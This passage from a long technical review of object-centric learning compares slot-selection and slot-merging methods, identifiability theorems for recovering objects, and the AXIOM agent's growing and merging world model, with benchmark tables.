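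The decision to keep a slot has to be all or nothing. When Fan and colleagues allowed partial decisions, the model could shrink every slot's weight towards zero at the same rate. This almost eliminated the penalty but left each slot's share of the image unchanged, because the shares depend only on the relative sizes of the weights. The model kept using all 24 slots and scored about the same as without a penalty, apart from a slightly higher mBO.

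With proper decisions, AdaSlot reached an ARI of 76.7 on MOVi-E, slightly above the best fixed number of slots. A version of DINOSAUR that received the true number of objects for each image scored 75.0, so having the right number evidently doesn't ensure that a model divides the image in the right places. On COCO, AdaSlot scored 39.0, far above the 20.8 of a model with 33 fixed slots but below the 41.9 of a model with six. Some of its apparent mistakes on COCO are debatable, such as giving a girl's head and her T-shirt separate slots when the reference mask covers the whole girl.

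Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *QASA* that a penalty on the number of slots is the wrong remedy because it conflicts with reconstruction, which always favours more slots. Their system instead selects slots by quality. A slot wins a patch if it has the largest attention weight there, and its quality is the share of its total attention that falls on patches it wins. A slot with weight 0.9 on ten patches that it wins and 0.1 on 30 others has a quality of 9/12, or 0.75. If two slots each have weight 0.5 on every patch of an object, and each wins half of the patches, both have a quality of 0.5.

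During training, QASA selects slots in order of quality until they cover 80 percent of the patches, skipping any slot whose attention falls mostly on patches already covered. The decoder uses only the selected slots. At test time, QASA does not select slots. It assigns each patch to the slot with the largest weight, so slots that receive no patches drop out.

On COCO, QASA has an mBO of 36.7, compared with 27.4 for AdaSlot. Part of this difference comes from QASA's transformer decoder, but QASA still reaches 33.6 with the same type of decoder as AdaSlot. With the transformer decoder, it also does better than SPOT, a strong model with a fixed number of slots, which scores 35.0.

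These results support selecting slots by quality, but the argument that AdaSlot's penalty conflicts with fit is weaker. Every simplicity penalty conflicts with fit, and without that conflict the learner in the grey image would have placed rectangles on noise. QASA also limits the number of slots, through thresholds for coverage and overlap, one of which is set differently for photographs and synthetic scenes. The more convincing objection is that AdaSlot's penalty is the same for a slot that vaguely covers half the picture as for one that fits a cup exactly. In Ouyang and colleagues' own tests on COCO, selecting slots for coverage alone gave an mBO of 25.3, no better than using all of them, and ranking them by quality raised it to 35.0.

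### Removing duplicates

*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for slots that hold the same kind of content. It learns 512 prototypes from slots across the whole data set. After running Slot Attention once, it matches each slot to the nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps the first and masks the others. It then runs Slot Attention again, starting from the prototypes that remain.

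On COCO, the method improves modestly on plain Slot Attention, raising foreground ARI from 38.6 to 40.3 and mBO from 27.7 to 29.5. Without the masking step, the scores are 38.2 and 28.5, so removing duplicates contributes to the gains. When Liu and colleagues added the method to a video model, the ARI rose much more, from 49.0 to 67.3.

The rule could also remove real objects. The prototypes tend to represent kinds of objects, and Liu and colleagues show one that matches keyboards and another that matches umbrellas. If a photograph contains two umbrellas and their slots match the same prototype, the system would mask one slot, just as it would if the two slots held halves of a single umbrella.

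### Starting with two slots

Adding slots gradually can also prevent splitting. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, start with only two slots when training on video, so the slots have to divide each scene very coarsely. They add more slots after 10 percent of the training and again after 25 percent. Each new slot is a slightly altered copy of an existing one, and slots responsible for more of the reconstruction error get more copies. For YouTube videos, the number of slots goes from two to three to seven.

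The model ends with the same number of slots as the comparison model, and it still has no penalty on using a slot. The two differ in the order of learning. The Apperception Engine also favored simple theories apart from its penalty, because it tried small signatures before large ones.

On the YouTube videos, the foreground ARI rose from 38.0 to 44.8 and mBO from 33.7 to 35.5. Moon and colleagues also counted the slots per detected object, which fell from 1.38 to 1.26. The number of objects per slot fell slightly too, so the model split objects less often without merging them more often. This direct count is useful because ARI and mBO disagree on some data. On MOVi-C, synthetic scenes with three to ten objects, the ARI rose from 69.3 to 77.6 while mBO stayed almost the same.

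The method made little difference on MOVi-E, and Moon and colleagues say this is because merging is the main problem there. Their schedule ends with 15 slots, but the scenes contain 11 to 23 objects plus a background, so some merging is inevitable in many of them.

### Merging slots while the network learns

Chatzisavvas and colleagues let the network start with too many slots and added a merge step. For every pair of slots, they compare the attention weights p and q over all patches:

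overlap = Σ pq / Σ (p + q − pq)

As long as the largest overlap is above a threshold, the method merges that pair of slots and recomputes the overlaps. The merged slot is an average of the two, weighted by how much attention each had. If one slot had a total weight of 30 and the other 10, the result is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. The threshold comes from the distribution of overlaps in each data set. Merging begins later in training, once the slots correspond to something stable.

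The weights at each patch add up to one, so the overlap between two slots is at most 0.25/0.75, or one third, which occurs when they share an object equally. If one slot covers a person's head and another covers the torso, with no sharing, their overlap is zero and the method leaves them separate. The merge step therefore repairs objects that several slots share, but not objects that the network has split into parts that don't overlap.

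DINOSAUR without merging has an mBO of 42.4 on MOVi-C, a figure Chatzisavvas and colleagues took from an earlier paper. Adding the merge step to an already trained network raised the score to 44.53, and training with the merge step raised it to 48.35. Merging after training resembles the correction by Guha, Ho and Nguyen, which merges nearly identical components of a fitted mixture. The gain was larger when the network could adjust its slots to being merged. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues blocked the learning signal from passing through the merge step, the score fell to 45.39.

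On PASCAL VOC, merging the surplus slots raised the class-level mBO from the original network's 51.2 to 55.34, while switching them off left it almost unchanged at 51.15. The improvement therefore depends on combining the slots, not just on having fewer of them. A slot that shares an object with another apparently holds information the other lacks.

The foreground ARI improved far more, doubling from 32.24 to 64.11 on MOVi-E. Chatzisavvas and colleagues mention this only to explain why they don't use the measure, which favours under-segmentation (too few regions). In the example with one large and five small objects, merging the small ones hardly lowered the ARI, which supports their caution. Still, some of the increase probably reflects better segmentation. Their network starts with 25 slots on MOVi-E, enough to split many large objects, and the ARI penalises such splits heavily. Moon and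 colleagues prefer the foreground ARI for this reason. Pairwise precision and recall would show how much of the doubling came from repaired splits and how much from new merges.

The table compares the mBO of the methods that choose or merge slots with that of two methods that use a fixed number of slots. In the decoder column, "separate" means the decoder draws each slot on its own.

| Method | Decoder | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
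|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, fixed slots | separate | 39.1 | 35.5 |
| AdaSlot | separate | 35.6 | 29.8 |
| MetaSlot | separate | 35.0 | not reported |
| QASA | separate | 42.2 | 34.6 |
| SPOT, fixed slots | transformer | 47.3 | 40.1 |
| QASA | transformer | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| DINOSAUR with merging | transformer | 48.35 | 39.56 |
| SPOT with merging | transformer | 49.50 | 41.39 |

Differences of a few points between studies may not mean much. Fixed-slot DINOSAUR with separate decoding scores 39.1 on MOVi-C in the table, but its best score in Fan and colleagues' tests was 35.0. AdaSlot therefore looks worse than its baseline in the table but slightly better in those tests. The choice of decoder affects scores more than most of the repairs do. On synthetic scenes, a well-chosen fixed number of slots is still hard to beat without merging.

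### Do segmentation models make slots unnecessary?

All of these scores are well below those of models trained to segment images using ready-made masks. In Rubinstein and colleagues' comparison on MOVi-E, the segmentation model that scored 63.8 was HQES, and a larger one, SAM, reached an mBO of 69.7. HQES was trained on only about 151,000 images, compared with 11 million for SAM, and neither was trained on MOVi scenes. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely a solved problem. Cutting out each object with a mask and encoding it separately gives one vector per object, for any number of objects.

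They tested this on images with misleading backgrounds, where a classifier may recognise the setting instead of the object. On one such set, classification accuracy was 78.5 percent with masks from HQES and 71.5 percent with masks from a slot network. Using masks this way requires choosing the right object's mask, which they say remains difficult.

Part of the gap in mBO comes from the rough edges of the slot networks' masks. Slot networks of this kind usually divide an image into a coarse grid, such as 14 by 14 patches, and then enlarge the result. On MOVi-E, the gap is smaller in foreground ARI, which is less sensitive to edges: HQES scores 87.2 and the best slot network scores 71.1. That gap is still large, and sharper edges alone would not close it.

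A defender of slots can reply that the two kinds of model serve different aims. HQES, the segmentation model, learned from masks that already reflected a choice of granularity. This hardly matters if the aim is to find objects in photographs, but it means that the model's success doesn't explain where a division into objects comes from, or show that objects can emerge from reconstruction and limited capacity.

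Another reply is that a mask is less than a posited object. The mask of a ball shows which pixels belong to it now, but doesn't predict where the ball will be after it rolls behind a box. A slot is part of a model that generates the scene, so one can change the slot and see how the scene changes. Chatzisavvas and colleagues tried this with SlotDiffusion, a slot network that can produce realistic images. Deleting a slot often left pieces of the object behind, because other slots held the rest of it. After those slots were merged, deleting one slot removed the whole object. Checking whether deleting one slot removes the whole object is the isolation test for a posited object, and a network can fail it even if a slot fits the object's outline well.

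Rubinstein and colleagues agree that finding objects shouldn't be the final goal. They think it's too restrictive to judge a model mainly by whether each slot isolates one object, and want more tests of what object representations are good for. In Chatzisavvas and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, merging raised the accuracy of naming the object in a slot from 80.5 to 83.0 percent, a smaller change than in the segmentation scores. Whether slots help an agent plan and act is a separate question, since an agent may need to distinguish only the things that affect its success.

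## Under what conditions are the true objects provably recovered?

A network can reconstruct every image perfectly and still mix the objects across its slots, so good reconstruction alone can't explain why slot networks often find the right objects in synthetic scenes. Several theorems assume that a true generator, such as a graphics program, turns one slot of numbers per object into an image, and give conditions under which a learned model must recover those slots without mixing them.

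### Two sprites and a rotated code

Suppose a program draws two sprites, small coloured shapes on a black background, at heights z₁ and z₂. A model could keep each height in its own slot. It could also keep these two numbers instead:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

This is the same pair of heights rotated by 45 degrees. The decoder can undo the rotation and draw the same image. But raising u₁ by 1.41 lifts both sprites by 1, and raising u₂ by 1.41 lowers the first sprite and lifts the second. The code fails the isolation test because no slot moves just one sprite.

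Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, give the general argument. Let f be the true decoder and v any invertible transformation of the latent variables. A model with the code v⁻¹(z) and a decoder that applies v first and then f produces

f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z)

so no amount of data can distinguish it from the true one.

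The usual simplicity penalties don't help in this example. If the two heights are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, so are u₁ and u₂, and both models have the same evidence. The first layer of a neural network can also absorb the rotation without extra weights. Like green and grue, each code looks simple in its own coordinates.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that assuming the latent variables are independent isn't enough to recover them if the decoder can be any nonlinear function. Independence would also be a poor assumption for objects, because a coffee cup in a scene makes a table more likely. The theorems below restrict the decoder instead, which amounts to restricting the description language.

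### One slot for each pixel

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved the first such theorem for objects. It makes two assumptions about the true generator. The first, compositionality, is that small changes to at most one slot can affect any given pixel:

if ∂xₙ/∂z_k ≠ 0, then ∂xₙ/∂z_j = 0 for every other slot j

Here xₙ is the value of pixel n. The slot that affects a pixel can differ between images because objects move. The rotated code breaks the rule that at most one slot affects each pixel in a given image, because a pixel at the edge of a sprite changes with both u₁ and u₂.

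Compositionality alone would let one slot hold two separate balls. The other assumption, irreducibility, excludes this. Take the pixels that a slot affects and divide them into two groups, S₁ and S₂. The rank of a group is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the slot can change its pixels. A slot is irreducible if, for every such division,

rank(S₁) + rank(S₂) > rank(S₁ and S₂ together)

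A ball with a horizontal position, a vertical position and a grey level can change in three ways. Each half of the ball can also change in three ways, because it depends on the same three numbers. The halves' counts add up to 6, which is more than the whole ball's 3, so the ball is one object. If a slot holds two unrelated balls, each ball can change in three ways and the pair can change in six. The separate counts add up to the count for the pair, so the slot is reducible.

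By the theorem, a model recovers the true slots if its own decoder is compositional and the model is invertible, so that it loses no information about the image. Each learned slot then contains all the information about one object and none about the others. The order of the slots is arbitrary, and a slot may record position in different coordinates from the generator's.

Suppose a model has two slots with three numbers each, just enough to store the six properties of two balls. If slot 1 draws the left half of ball A and slot 2 draws the right half, compositionality prevents them from sharing information at a pixel, so each has to store A's position and grey level. That leaves no numbers for ball B. By irreducibility, any other way of dividing a ball between slots also duplicates some information, so the scene no longer fits.

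This saves numbers in the same way that describing one rectangle instead of two saved bits, except that the model now has a fixed supply of numbers rather than a penalty on bits. The proof requires that supply to be exactly what the two balls need, which is six. With nine numbers, the model could store ball A twice and still have room for ball B. Real slot networks nearly always have spare capacity, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

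Brady and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data that met its assumptions, using 180 small networks with two, three or five slots. To measure violations of compositionality, they multiplied each pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to another and summed the products over all pixels and pairs of slots. Networks recovered the true slots when both this total and the reconstruction error were low, and recovered them less well when the total was high.

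They also trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four sprites. Each model had 64 latent numbers, although four sprites have only 20 properties. Recovery still tended to improve as the reconstruction error and the overlap between slots fell, but the slots also contained some information about other objects. The decoders presumably didn't use this extra information, which would explain how a network's masks can separate the objects even when its slots mix information about them.

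### Images that add up

Compositionality is a strict condition, since a pixel where two lights overlap already violates it. Lachapelle and colleagues studied a weaker one, in which the decoder draws a separate image from each slot and adds them:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

Two slots may now affect the same pixel, as long as neither changes the effect of the other.

Additivity doesn't always prevent mixing. Suppose two lamps are fixed in place and only their brightness varies. The image is the first brightness times one pattern plus the second brightness times another. If we rewrite it in terms of the sum and difference of the two brightnesses, it is still a sum of two images, so both the rotated code and the true one are additive. With moving sprites, pixels depend nonlinearly on position, and in the rotated code the effect of one coordinate on a pixel depends on the other. The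 theorem therefore requires the true decoder to be sufficiently nonlinear.

It also requires the training scenes to form one connected set, so that small changes lead from any scene to any other. If there is a gap between two groups of scenes, a model could put the left ball in slot 1 for one group and in slot 2 for the other, much like the objects that switched balls at frame 500. Recovery got worse in tests with such a gap.

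Lachapelle and colleagues compared an additive decoder with an unrestricted one on images of two moving balls. Both reconstructed the images well. The score in the table measures how well each learned slot predicts the matching true one, with 100 as the maximum.

| Images | Unrestricted decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Balls move in both directions, independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
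| Balls move in both directions, with dependence | 78.1 | 99.9 |

In the first test, no training image had both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could still generate such images by adding a high left ball to a high right one, but the unrestricted decoder could not. In the other two tests, the experimenters removed every image in which one ball hid part of the other, because an additive decoder can't represent occlusion.

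The theorem also requires the user to decide in advance how the latent numbers divide into slots. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a trade-off in which smaller slots give a stronger guarantee but allow fewer kinds of image. They leave open whether a model could learn the division from data.

### Interaction asymmetry

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) then proposed a principle that covers both theorems, which is that parts of the same concept have more complex interactions than parts of different concepts. For example, one can move a car without changing the street, but can't move the car's front half and leave the back half behind. Different objects can still affect each other, as when a cylinder's reflection appears on a cube.

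Derivatives make "complex" precise. Let a and b be two latent numbers and x any pixel.

- They have no interaction, or order 0, if they never affect the same pixel: (∂x/∂a)(∂x/∂b) = 0.
- They have at most first-order interaction if both may affect a pixel but neither changes the other's effect: ∂²x/∂a∂b = 0.
- They have at most second-order interaction if a may change the effect of b, but no latent number changes how strongly it does so. All third derivatives that involve both a and b are then zero.

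If x = a² + b³, the interaction between a and b is first-order. If x = ab, where a is the brightness of a lamp and b is the share of light that a wall reflects, the interaction is second-order.

Interaction asymmetry holds at level n if different slots have at most nth-order interaction and no slot can be split into two parts that also have at most nth-order interaction. At level 0, this is equivalent to compositionality plus irreducibility. At level 1, it covers the additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues. "Interaction Asymmetry: A General Principle for Learning Composable Abstractions" (2024) proves recovery of the true objects for levels 0, 1 and 2, and suggests that the same proof strategy should work for higher levels.

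The disentanglement theorem assumes that the true generator is smooth and invertible, and that it still satisfies the asymmetry after any linear change of coordinates within a slot. It also assumes sufficient independence, a technical condition that prevents the derivatives of different slots from duplicating one another. The training scenes must again form a connected set without certain kinds of gaps. Under these conditions, any invertible model with at most nth-order interaction between its slots recovers the true slots.

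The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model spreads one object over two slots. Since the model is invertible, it keeps all the information about the object, so some part A of the object is in one slot and another part B is in the other. By assumption, A and B interact at a higher order than n. The decoder allows only nth-order interaction between slots, so it can't draw the object correctly. This argument would fail if the new code simplified the interaction between A and B, but the conditions on coordinates and independence rule that out.

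Some concepts may not satisfy the asymmetry. Brady and colleagues mention an object's horizontal position as a doubtful case, because a single number may interact with itself in a very simple way.

### Two penalties compared

The theorem requires a model to be invertible without surplus latent numbers and to limit the interaction between slots. In the same paper, Brady and colleagues turned each requirement into a penalty and tested them separately. Their networks minimise

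reconstruction error + α × interaction penalty + β × KL penalty

The decoder is a transformer in which every pixel divides its attention among the slots. At each pixel, the interaction penalty multiplies the attention weights of each pair of slots and adds up the products. A pixel with weights of 0.5 on two slots adds 0.25, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.09, and one that attends to a single slot adds nothing. The KL penalty replaces the exact count of latent numbers. The network has far more latent numbers than it needs, 160 on the simpler images, and the penalty pushes the extra ones to carry no information.

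Two metrics measure the result using the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent number. J-ARI assigns each pixel to the slot with the largest effect on it, then compares this grouping with the true objects using the adjusted Rand index. The Jacobian Interaction Score (JIS) also accounts for the effects of other slots, by averaging the largest slot's share of the total effect over all pixels. If three slots affect a pixel with strengths 8, 1 and 1, the pixel's JIS is 80 percent, although J-ARI assigns it wholly to the first slot.

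The Sprites images contain two to four flat shapes that rarely overlap. CLEVR6 has two to six rendered solids with shadows and reflections. The scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Encoder / decoder | Penalties | Sprites J-ARI | Sprites JIS | CLEVR6 J-ARI | CLEVR6 JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer / transformer | none | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer / transformer | interaction | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
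| Transformer / transformer | KL | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer / transformer | both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention / transformer | none | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Slot Attention / separate per slot | none | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement. On Sprites, the KL penalty alone raised JIS by 36 points and the interaction penalty alone raised it by 17. Adding the interaction penalty to the KL penalty gained only 2 more points. On CLEVR6, the interaction penalty alone didn't help. With a transformer decoder, the KL penalty also separated the slots better than Slot Attention, although the penalty makes no reference to objects.

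Training with the KL penalty alone also indirectly lowered the interaction penalty. This is likely because the duplication in the 2023 proof raises the KL penalty here, as it does in MONet.

But neither penalty rules out merging. If one slot held every object and all pixels attended to it, the interaction penalty would be zero, and the KL penalty needn't be any higher than with separate slots. Each slot in the Sprites experiment has 32 numbers, enough for the 20 or so properties of four sprites. Brady and colleagues mention that the KL penalty could in principle cause merging, but they never saw it happen. The theorem rules out merging by assuming that each slot has exactly as many numbers as an object needs, but the experiment had no such limit. Something else, perhaps the architecture or the course of training, must have kept the objects apart.

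The comparison with Slot Attention and a separate decoder is harder to interpret. That model has a much higher JIS on CLEVR6 (95.3 against 83.8), but it failed to draw the reflections between objects. A pixel in a reflection depends on two objects, so a perfect JIS would be a mistake there. The two models have almost the same J-ARI. Brady and colleagues chose which models to test by their J-ARI and JIS on separate validation images. J-ARI requires the true masks, so the procedure was not completely unsupervised.

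### A car door, a flock, a shadow and a reflection

The theorems' definition of an object doesn't always match ours. Suppose a slot describes a car with a door that opens, using two numbers for position, one for colour and one for the door's angle. The body can change in three ways, the door in four, and the whole car in four. Since 3 + 4 is more than 4, the car counts as one object under the 2023 theorem.

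A door taken off its hinges can still count as one object with the car. If the door can lie anywhere but always has the car's colour, the two together can change in six ways, fewer than the 3 + 4 you get by counting them separately. A single shared property is enough to make them one object. The theorem predicts two objects only if the door's colour can also vary separately, which brings the total to seven.

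If each bird in a flock can move by itself, even slightly, the theorem predicts one object per bird. This holds however closely the birds' movements agree, because the theorem allows any correlation between objects as long as every combination is possible. If the birds only ever move as a rigid formation, the theorem predicts that the flock is one object. The MDL learner with two patches behaved differently because it weighed how many bits a separate velocity would save.

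If two identical birds swap places, the image stays the same, so it doesn't determine which slot held which bird. The generator is therefore not invertible, and the original theorem does not apply.

A shadow on a fixed floor depends only on the ball that casts it. The ball and the shadow share a position, so the theorem implies that they form one object, though most people would count two. If the floor has its own slot, for example because its brightness varies, none of these theorems applies. Compositionality fails because the pixels in the shadow depend on two slots, and additivity fails because the shadow multiplies the brightness of the floor. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, but this doesn't help where the ball hides the floor. The second-order theorem allows products, but only of one latent number from each slot, and the shadow depends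 on the ball's position in a more complicated way.

A ball and its image in a fixed mirror form one object with two visible pieces. If the mirror is the side of a cube that can move, the reflection depends on the positions of both objects, and the theorems for levels 0 to 2 generally don't apply. The network with both penalties still reproduced the reflections in CLEVR6 and mostly separated the objects. The conditions are sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

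### How much overlap is too much

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) extends the theory to some of these cases. Its theorems require the generator to be invertible only for small changes, which removes the basic obstacle with identical birds. However, the set of possible scenes must meet further conditions. The theorems also cover models with fewer slots than objects. Such a model may merge objects, but it does not split them. There is no corresponding guarantee for models with too many slots, and slot networks tend to split objects in that case.

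One of the conditions for provable recovery is itself a kind of simplicity. It requires the true code to have fewer links between latent numbers and pixels than any code that mixes the objects, where a latent number is linked to every pixel it affects. For example, if two objects have one latent number each, and each number affects 100 pixels, 40 of them shared, then the true code has 200 links. A number that mixes the two objects affects at least the 120 pixels that are not shared, even if its effects cancel on the shared ones. Replacing either true number with a mixture therefore raises the total to at least 220.

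If the two objects share 60 pixels, only 80 remain outside the overlap, and a number that mixes the objects could have fewer links than one that describes a single object. With one number per object, the condition therefore always holds if each object shares less than half of its pixels with the others. Objects with several properties are harder to analyse.

Counting links directly is not practical in training, so Matthes and colleagues used the 2023 measure of overlap between slots instead. On artificial data with two, three or five slots, this worked well when the overlap was small. With more overlap, training increasingly got stuck in poor solutions, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it covers only the best possible model.

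Another version of the theory allows partial occlusion, shadows and reflections, provided that for any two latent variables from different objects, each affects at least one pixel that the other doesn't. An object visible only in a reflection still violates this condition, because every pixel it affects also depends on the mirror.

### Combinations that never appeared in training

Recovering the objects in familiar scenes doesn't ensure that the slots still work in new ones. For example, a model's training images might contain red squares or blue triangles, but never both together. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under its assumptions, an additive decoder that has learned to render each object correctly also renders new combinations correctly. The encoder needs separate treatment because ordinary training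 doesn't train it to infer slots from images of new combinations.

One solution is to combine slots from different images, let the decoder draw the result, and train the encoder to recover the slots from the drawing. With this additional training, the model provably recovers the objects in every combination, provided it has seen each object in all its possible states. In practice, the method didn't work for images with more than two objects.

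Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* why an encoder is harder to constrain than a decoder. A limit on interaction between slots has a simple form for a decoder because it applies directly to the slots and is the same everywhere. The matching condition for an encoder depends on the shape of the set of possible images, including those the model has never seen, so a designer can't build it into the encoder.

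A test of the theory used realistic synthetic images of animals against various backgrounds. Encoders trained from scratch identified the animals and the background correctly in almost every image with a familiar combination. On new pairings of animal and background, the two supervised encoders got fewer than one image in 10,000 completely right, and an unsupervised one got 7.9 percent. On new pairs of animals, which never overlapped in the images, all of them scored at least 95.9 percent. This fits the theory, because animals that don't overlap don't interact, which makes the condition on the encoder simpler.

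Encoders pretrained on large image collections did much better on new backgrounds. So did models that used their decoder, either to generate new training images or to adjust the slots until the decoded image matched the input. For new combinations of animal and texture, Brady and colleagues could use only the adjustment method, because the texture was in the same slot as the animal and the model could not recombine them.

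## What happens when an agent adds and merges entities while it learns to act?

The slot networks described so far learn from images that someone else collected. An agent collects its own data by acting, and its designers can judge an entity by its effect on reward as well as by how well it fits the image. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an agent of the same name that adds and merges parts of its world model while it learns simple video games. The agent contains no neural network, so its designers could inspect the components directly.

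### Four mixtures in one agent

AXIOM consists of four mixture models, each with a stick-breaking prior that allows new components to be added. The slot mixture models each pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and each slot is a normal distribution over them. The centre of the distribution gives an object's position and colour, and its spread gives the width and height. A slot also records the object's velocity and how long it has been out of sight.

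The type mixture groups slots by colour, width and height, so all red balls of one size can share a type. The motion mixture contains patterns such as free flight or a paddle moving left. Each pattern is a linear rule that computes an object's next state from its current one, and any object can use any pattern.

The interaction mixture predicts which motion pattern an object will follow. Each of its clusters describes a kind of situation by the object's type, position and velocity, the type and distance of the nearest other object, the agent's action, the reward, and the resulting motion pattern. One cluster might describe a ball that reaches the paddle and bounces off.

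Ten identical balls, like the ten identical patches, therefore need only one type. Each ball has its own slot, but they all share the same laws of motion.

### When a new component opens

All four mixtures grow by the same rule. For a new observation y, AXIOM computes the log probability density that each existing component gives it. It opens a new component if the best of these scores is below

log p₀(y) + log α

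where p₀ is the density under an empty component and α controls how readily the mixture grows. Otherwise, y joins the component with the best score.

Suppose a simplified type mixture records only grey levels and has one type, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. An empty component spreads its probability evenly over 256 levels, so log p₀ is −5.55 in natural logarithms. With α = 0.1, log α is −2.30, and the threshold, log p₀ + log α, is −7.85. An object with grey level 125 scores −6.35 and joins the existing type, while one with grey level 135 scores −9.35 and gets a new type. The boundary lies 30 grey levels from the mean, and lowering α to 0.0001 moves it to 48.

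Unlike MDL, this rule judges each observation separately, so a difference of 20 grey levels never opens a new type by itself, however often it recurs. The rule can also add unneeded types, because about one in 420 observations from the existing type will differ from the mean by more than 30 levels by chance. AXIOM's designers list fixed thresholds for the published experiments, such as −10 for the interaction mixture, instead of one that changes with y.

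AXIOM detects objects in an image by finding the pixel that its current slots explain worst. If that pixel's score is below the threshold, it adds a slot there, refits the slots and repeats the process, up to ten times. One badly explained pixel is enough to add a slot, so a tiny ball can get one as easily as a large wall. This suits the test games, where every sprite has a single colour. In a photograph, the same rule would probably add slots for bits of texture.

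When a slot loses all its pixels, AXIOM keeps the slot but lowers the probability that the object is present and stops using the slot to learn about motion. It also records how long the object has been gone, which lets it predict when something will reappear on the screen.

### Merging situations

As the interaction mixture grows, it accumulates many clusters that each describe a single event. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries to merge some of them, a step known as Bayesian model reduction. It considers up to 2,000 pairs of clusters, favouring pairs in which each cluster fits the other well. It then generates data from its own model and tests how well the merged cluster predicts the next reward and the next motion pattern. AXIOM keeps the merge if a lower bound on the log evidence for these predictions doesn't fall.

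This step merges interaction clusters, not visible objects, so two balls on the screen keep their separate slots. Suppose a ball has hit the bottom of the screen in two places, and AXIOM lost a point each time. If AXIOM merges the clusters for those two hits, the new cluster also covers the space between them, so the model predicts a loss in places where the ball has never landed.

A simplified calculation shows when merging two clusters raises the evidence, which is the probability the model gives the data. Suppose the reward can be −1, 0 or +1, and a new cluster gives each a probability of 1/3. If two clusters each contain a single reward of −1, keeping them separate gives the data a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. Merging them gives 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, because the first −1 raises the probability of the second to 1/2. If one cluster contains a −1 and the other a 0, merging gives only 1/3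 × 1/4, or 1/12. This is less than 1/9, so it is better to keep them separate.

### Ten games with and without merging

AXIOM's designers compared it with BBF, which learns without a world model, and DreamerV3, which trains inside a learned neural world model. They built ten games with simple graphics and gave each agent 10,000 steps to learn. The table gives the total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs.

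| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −87 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 165 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 141 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −45 | −96 | −55 |

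Merging made the largest difference in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions. It lets AXIOM apply what it learns in one place elsewhere, so it doesn't have to learn separately at each location that coins are good and dogs are bad.

In Cross, the player has to cross a road with eight lanes of traffic, and merging made the result worse. AXIOM's designers attribute this to curiosity. AXIOM chooses actions by expected reward plus information gain, which is how much it expects to learn about its interaction clusters. The merge step puts all safe upward moves into one cluster, and the agent soon has little left to learn about it. Collisions with cars of different colours remain informative, so the agent runs into them. Without merging, each position has its own cluster, and the agent is drawn to the top of the screen, which it has rarely visited. The size of the effect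 is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation was 36 with merging and 25 without).

When the designers removed information gain but kept merging, the agent's total reward in Cross rose to −7, the best of any version, because it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions. Over a short trial, an agent that has learned very little can earn a higher total reward than one that has learned more.

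*AXIOM* says its agent matches or beats both rivals in every game, but both rivals scored higher in Cross and Drive. The other comparisons mostly support the claim. However, AXIOM received full frames of 210 by 160 pixels, while the rivals received smaller versions. The rivals could also improve with more training. BBF did about as well on Hunt after 100,000 steps as AXIOM had after 10,000.

### New colours, new types

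Halfway through some runs, the designers changed the colour of every sprite and the background. AXIOM added types in response. In Explode, where a player catches falling bombs, it gave the recoloured player and bomb new types but assigned the recoloured bomber to the player's old type. AXIOM had to relearn how the new types behave, so its performance often dropped before recovering.

Changing squares into circles and triangles did little harm to AXIOM's performance. AXIOM describes shape only by width and height, so it represents a circle almost the same way as a square of equal size.

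The designers could fix the colour problem by setting AXIOM to ignore colour when it assigned types. In Explode, this restored the old types for the player, the bomber and the bomb. It didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where some rewards and obstacles differ only in colour. So whether AXIOM treated a recoloured object as a new type depended on which properties the designers let the type mixture use.

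AXIOM's designers acknowledge that people, not the agent, came up with its assumptions about objects. These assumptions specify what a slot records, that motion is piecewise linear, and that an object interacts with its nearest neighbour. A version with an interaction distance tuned to each game scored higher on most games. The designers hope future agents will learn such assumptions from data, which they think more complex games such as Minecraft will require.

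### The missing ball

Most agents with world models use neural networks that learn partly by reconstructing pixels. Omitting a small object adds little to the pixel error, so this training does little to make the network represent the object, even if the game depends on it.

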